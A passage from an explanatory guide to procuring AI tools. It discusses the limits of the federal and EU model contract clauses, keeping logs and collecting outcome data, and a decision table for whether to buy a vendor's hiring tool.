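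None of these gives a buyer any rights over a vendor until the terms are in a signed contract. GAO's April 2026 report treats the federal memorandum as current, but the memorandum sets out what agencies are to ask for and doesn't bind vendors directly.

The EU clauses are also non-binding, as Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes. They follow the 2024 text of the AI Act, so a buyer should check them against the 2026 amendments. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the latest update "really minor" and criticizes the official commentary for giving little help with fitting the clauses into a larger contract.

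Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that even the strictest contract can't remove all the risk, and that unrealistic demands about accuracy can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. Vendors will probably be more willing to keep logs than to guarantee an accuracy figure, and the buyer can use the logs and outcomes to calculate the figure itself.

But a contract can't provide outcomes that nobody collected, so the hotel chain would have to keep interviewing a small random sample of the applicants the tool rejects, and budget for it. A right to stop using the tool is also of little use if the buyer can't manage without it. Wong and colleagues couldn't test both versions of the sepsis model silently because the hospitals depended on them for patient care. The buyer should keep a manual process that staff still know how to use.

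### Deciding whether to buy

The buyer can now compare what it needs with the worst and best results that the evidence allows.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | The audit matches the buyer's use, and even the worst result it allows is good enough | The original employer keeps version 4 and needs it to advance at least half of qualified applicants. The interviews put that share between 59% and 78% |
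| Buy with conditions | The evidence is good enough today, but a known change could invalidate it | The vendor plans to replace version 4 next year, so the same employer insists on notice, a new trial and the right to go back |
| Trial first | The audit doesn't match the buyer's use, or the result could be good or bad enough to change the decision, and the buyer can afford to collect outcomes | The hotel chain has different jobs and applicants, and doesn't know how many of them are qualified |
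| Decline | Even the best result the evidence allows is too poor, or the vendor refuses to identify the version, permit a trial or provide logs | The original employer needs the tool to advance at least 80% of qualified applicants |
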